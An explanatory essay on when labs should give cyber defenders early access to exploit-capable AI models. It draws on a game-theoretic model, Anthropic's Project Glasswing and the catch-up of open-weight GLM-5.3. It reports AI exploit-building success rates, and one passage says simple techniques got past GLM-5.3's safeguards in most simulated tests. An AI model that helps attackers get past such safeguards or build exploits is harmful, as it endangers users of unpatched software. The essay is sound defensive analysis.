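Suppose attackers need 20 weeks to build an exploit, the vendor needs 11 to release a patch, and users need another nine to install it. Everyone has the patch by the time the exploit is ready. A better model then makes the attackers and the vendor twice as fast. The patch comes out after five and a half weeks, but users still take nine weeks to install it. The attackers are ready in week 10, when half the users still haven't installed the patch.

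A model that speeds up attackers and defenders equally can also help defenders. If attackers needed 10 weeks to develop an exploit and the vendor needed 20 to release a patch, doubling both speeds would cut the gap between exploit and patch from 10 weeks to five. The effect depends on who was ahead and on how much of the defenders' time is spent on steps that AI does not speed up.

Landolt and colleagues estimated weekly success rates for five AI models. The times below are the sums of the average waits for each step, for a single flaw and an attacker who does not use the patch.

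| Model that both sides use | Weeks until attackers have an exploit | Weeks until the vendor releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

With the two oldest models, the vendor finishes slightly before the attackers. With Mythos Preview, attackers finish three weeks before the vendor, mainly because their estimated weekly chance of building an exploit rises from 14% to 26%. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attackers' advantage to having fewer steps to complete, but in their estimates attackers finish first only with the later models, which are better at writing exploits.

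In the full game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o to 0.34 when both have Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

A head start lets defenders release a patch before attackers, who would otherwise finish first, can build an exploit. A vendor with Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks to release a patch, while attackers who still have Opus 4.6 need about 12 weeks to build an exploit. If attackers stay at the Opus 4.6 level, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47.

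### The 24-week window

For Mythos Preview, the lab's best choice in the game is a 24-week window. It cuts attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises defenders' welfare by 3.48, most of the 3.75 they would gain if attackers never got the new model.

The case for some head start holds up well within the game. Landolt and colleagues redrew the success rates at random 150 times for each of four successive releases, and giving defenders the model first was best in 80% to 95% of draws. The best length for the window is much less certain. With one flaw in the race instead of two, it is 12 weeks for Mythos Preview. The game never has more than three flaws, because the calculation grows too quickly as flaws are added, so it offers little evidence about a model that finds thousands.

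The best window also depends on c, the lab's cost per week of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this cost, so they tried a range of values and chose one that makes an intermediate window best. That value is 0.05, a twentieth of the damage from a week of attacks on one wholly unpatched flaw, so a 24-week delay costs the lab 1.2. If c were above about 0.145, the lab would do better to release immediately than to wait 24 weeks, though a shorter window might still be worthwhile. The lab counts only its own cost of waiting, so its best window may not be best for society.

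The success rates are guesses by a language model, GPT-5.1. It estimated each rate in the roles of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, using the same benchmark results for all five. Estimates from one model are likely to share its mistakes, so the range of 80% to 95% probably overstates how certain the result is.

Some of the panel's guesses look doubtful. It gave attackers with Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit, implying an average wait of over three weeks, but the PaperCut attackers broke into their first victim within hours of starting work. If every technical step took a few days, defenders would mainly need time for users to install patches, and the best window might be closer to nine weeks than 24.

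The panel may also have underestimated Mythos Preview's improvement over its predecessor. It thought the chance of building an exploit had nearly doubled. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and describes Mythos Preview as "in a different league". Larger jumps in capability lengthen the best window in the game, so this error would work in the opposite direction.

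Defenders in the game can see how far attackers have got, and can work first on the flaws that attackers are closest to exploiting. Landolt and colleagues argue that this makes defenders stronger whatever the lab does and does not change the lab's decision, but they did not test this. A vendor that cannot see attackers' progress might use its head start to fix flaws that nobody was going to exploit.

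The most doubtful assumption is that, until the window closes, no partner misuses its access, nobody steals the model, and no rival builds an equally good one. If attackers instead had a 5% chance each week of getting a comparable model, a 24-week window would protect defenders for only about 14 weeks on average, while the lab would still bear the cost of all 24. The final week would have only a 31% chance of protecting defenders, so the best window would be shorter.

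Leaks also make it riskier to withhold a model from both sides. If attackers stole a withheld model as good as Mythos Preview, they would need about seven weeks to build an exploit, while vendors limited to Opus 4.6 would need 13 weeks to release a patch.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. The head start was meant to prepare for this spread, which the game leaves out.

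Mozilla scanned Firefox with an early version of Claude Mythos. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

The total of 271 probably overstates how many attacks this prevented. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that the official notice for Firefox 150 lists more than 40 catalogued vulnerabilities and credits Claude with only three of them, which suggests that many of the 271 were minor. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. But few projects can afford to have elite researchers read all their code, so many of these flaws might have survived for years.

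By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In the game, however, damage depends more on how fast defenders write and test patches than on how fast they find flaws. A better measure of the head start would be how many of those flaws had patches, and how many users had installed them, before attackers had a similar model.

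The launch partners were mostly large American technology and security companies. Firefox users benefited without having access, because Mozilla fixed the browser for them. A hospital that had written its own booking system got nothing unless it was a partner, and Parcel's vendor would have been in the same position. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, roughly eight weeks after the project began.

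The game has only one defender, so it cannot represent this difference. If partners maintain the software behind 60% of the potential harm, a head start can produce at most about 60% of the benefit it has in the game. Adding partners protects more people but makes misuse more likely, as happens when a vendor shares an unpatched flaw with more organisations. A lab has more control than the organiser of an embargo, who cannot take back a leaked secret, because the lab can monitor how partners use a model on its own servers and close their accounts.

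The window did not end in a general release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the announcements that followed. The next version, Mythos 5, also went only to a small group of vetted partners. US export controls then made it unavailable for a time, and Anthropic later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. Defenders can therefore lose their advantage for reasons outside the lab's control.

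OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models that are best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If restrictions like these have no end date, defenders keep their lead until attackers get a comparable model from somebody else.

### How soon others catch up

Attackers are most likely to get a dual-use AI model from a lab that publishes the model's weights. In 2026, such open models caught up with closed models faster on some parts of an attack than on others.

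Competing models caught up first at finding flaws. The Chinese lab Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June, about ten weeks after Project Glasswing began. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that it roughly matched Mythos on targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% in August on CyberGym, a test that uses known vulnerabilities. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

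Mythos Preview kept its lead in building exploits for longer. Anthropic described tests on 41 browser flaws in which the model exploited 21 to run its own code. No other model exploited any under the same conditions, though one exploited two when using its maker's own supporting software.

At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". Vonk (2026) reports their main results in *Open weights, no brakes*: GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, it succeeded at 4% of tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6.

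Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about 20 weeks after Glasswing began. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning people about open models. But Fasano and colleagues also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber work.

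Open models are further behind closed models at carrying out a whole attack on a network than at short tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks, but nearly seven on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Its simulated networks also have no active defenders. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

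Combined scores suggest that closed models have a slightly longer lead over open-weight models than Anthropic's comparison does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two estimates can differ because a model can match another at writing browser exploits but still score lower on an index that combines many tests.

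Past trends may also be a poor guide to how long the next lead will last. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes Barry's index, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models. One might have expected open models to need over a year to match a jump of that size, but they nearly did so in five months on Anthropic's exploit tests. According to Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its cyber capability grew faster than expected during further training. A lab that waits for rivals to start training a new base model may therefore get little warning that they are catching up.

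The success rates in the game suggest that defenders should care more about a lead in building exploits than a lead in finding flaws. An attacker with Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks to find and exploit a flaw. Catching up with Mythos Preview at finding flaws shortens this by a little over a week, and catching up at building exploits as well shortens it by more than three further weeks. The lead in building exploits lasted about five months.

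### Fitting the window to the lead

By the game's estimates, a vendor with Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks to release a patch, and its users need another 9 to install it. The first Glasswing partners had about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, which was just enough time to release patches and have users install them for the flaws the partners began working on immediately. Organisations that joined in June had at most 12 weeks. On average, only about a quarter of their users would have installed a given patch before the weights came out.

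Vendors vary widely in how quickly they release fixes. Mozilla released its 271 fixes in the same month that Anthropic announced Glasswing. But the comparison favours including more defenders at the start over lengthening the window. Once an open model has caught up, withholding the original no longer keeps the capability from attackers, and defenders outside the programme go without the better tool. So if the lead lasts 20 weeks, the last four weeks of a 24-week window are largely wasted. GLM-5.3 was effectively a public release for defenders outside Glasswing, because they and the attackers could download it on the same day.

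Z.ai also gave defenders a head start of about two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. In the game, the defender cannot release a patch within two weeks, because the four steps take at least four rounds. Real partners could have used the time to find flaws and make simple repairs. Partners who already had Mythos Preview probably gained little, so places in Z.ai's programme were worth most to defenders whom Anthropic had left out.

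Rival closed labs also affect the timing of a release. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A lab that restricts its own model cannot control who gets access to a competitor's. If each lab expects the other to release first, both have less reason to wait. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to later work.

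So far there is little public evidence of the damage these comparisons suggest. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article on a company blog, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights were released, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But attackers who run a downloaded model leave no records with its maker, so investigators may be unable to tell which model was used. A month is also a short test, because the game's estimate is that attackers with a model this capable need seven weeks to find and exploit a flaw.

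### Signs of a badly timed release

The clearest sign that a lab ended its window too soon would be attackers using the model to exploit flaws that partners had found but not yet fixed. If most of the attacks hit software that no partner maintained, the lab probably admitted too few defenders. A window has lasted too long if open models can do the same work while defenders outside the programme are still waiting for access.

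A lab can track its lead over open models without waiting for attacks. With its partners' permission, it could set aside a few hundred flaws that the partners have found but not yet fixed, and privately test each new open model on the code containing them. If one model exploits 5% of the flaws and its successor exploits 40%, the lead is nearly gone. The lab should then quickly give more defenders access to its own model, and partners should release the patches they have ready.
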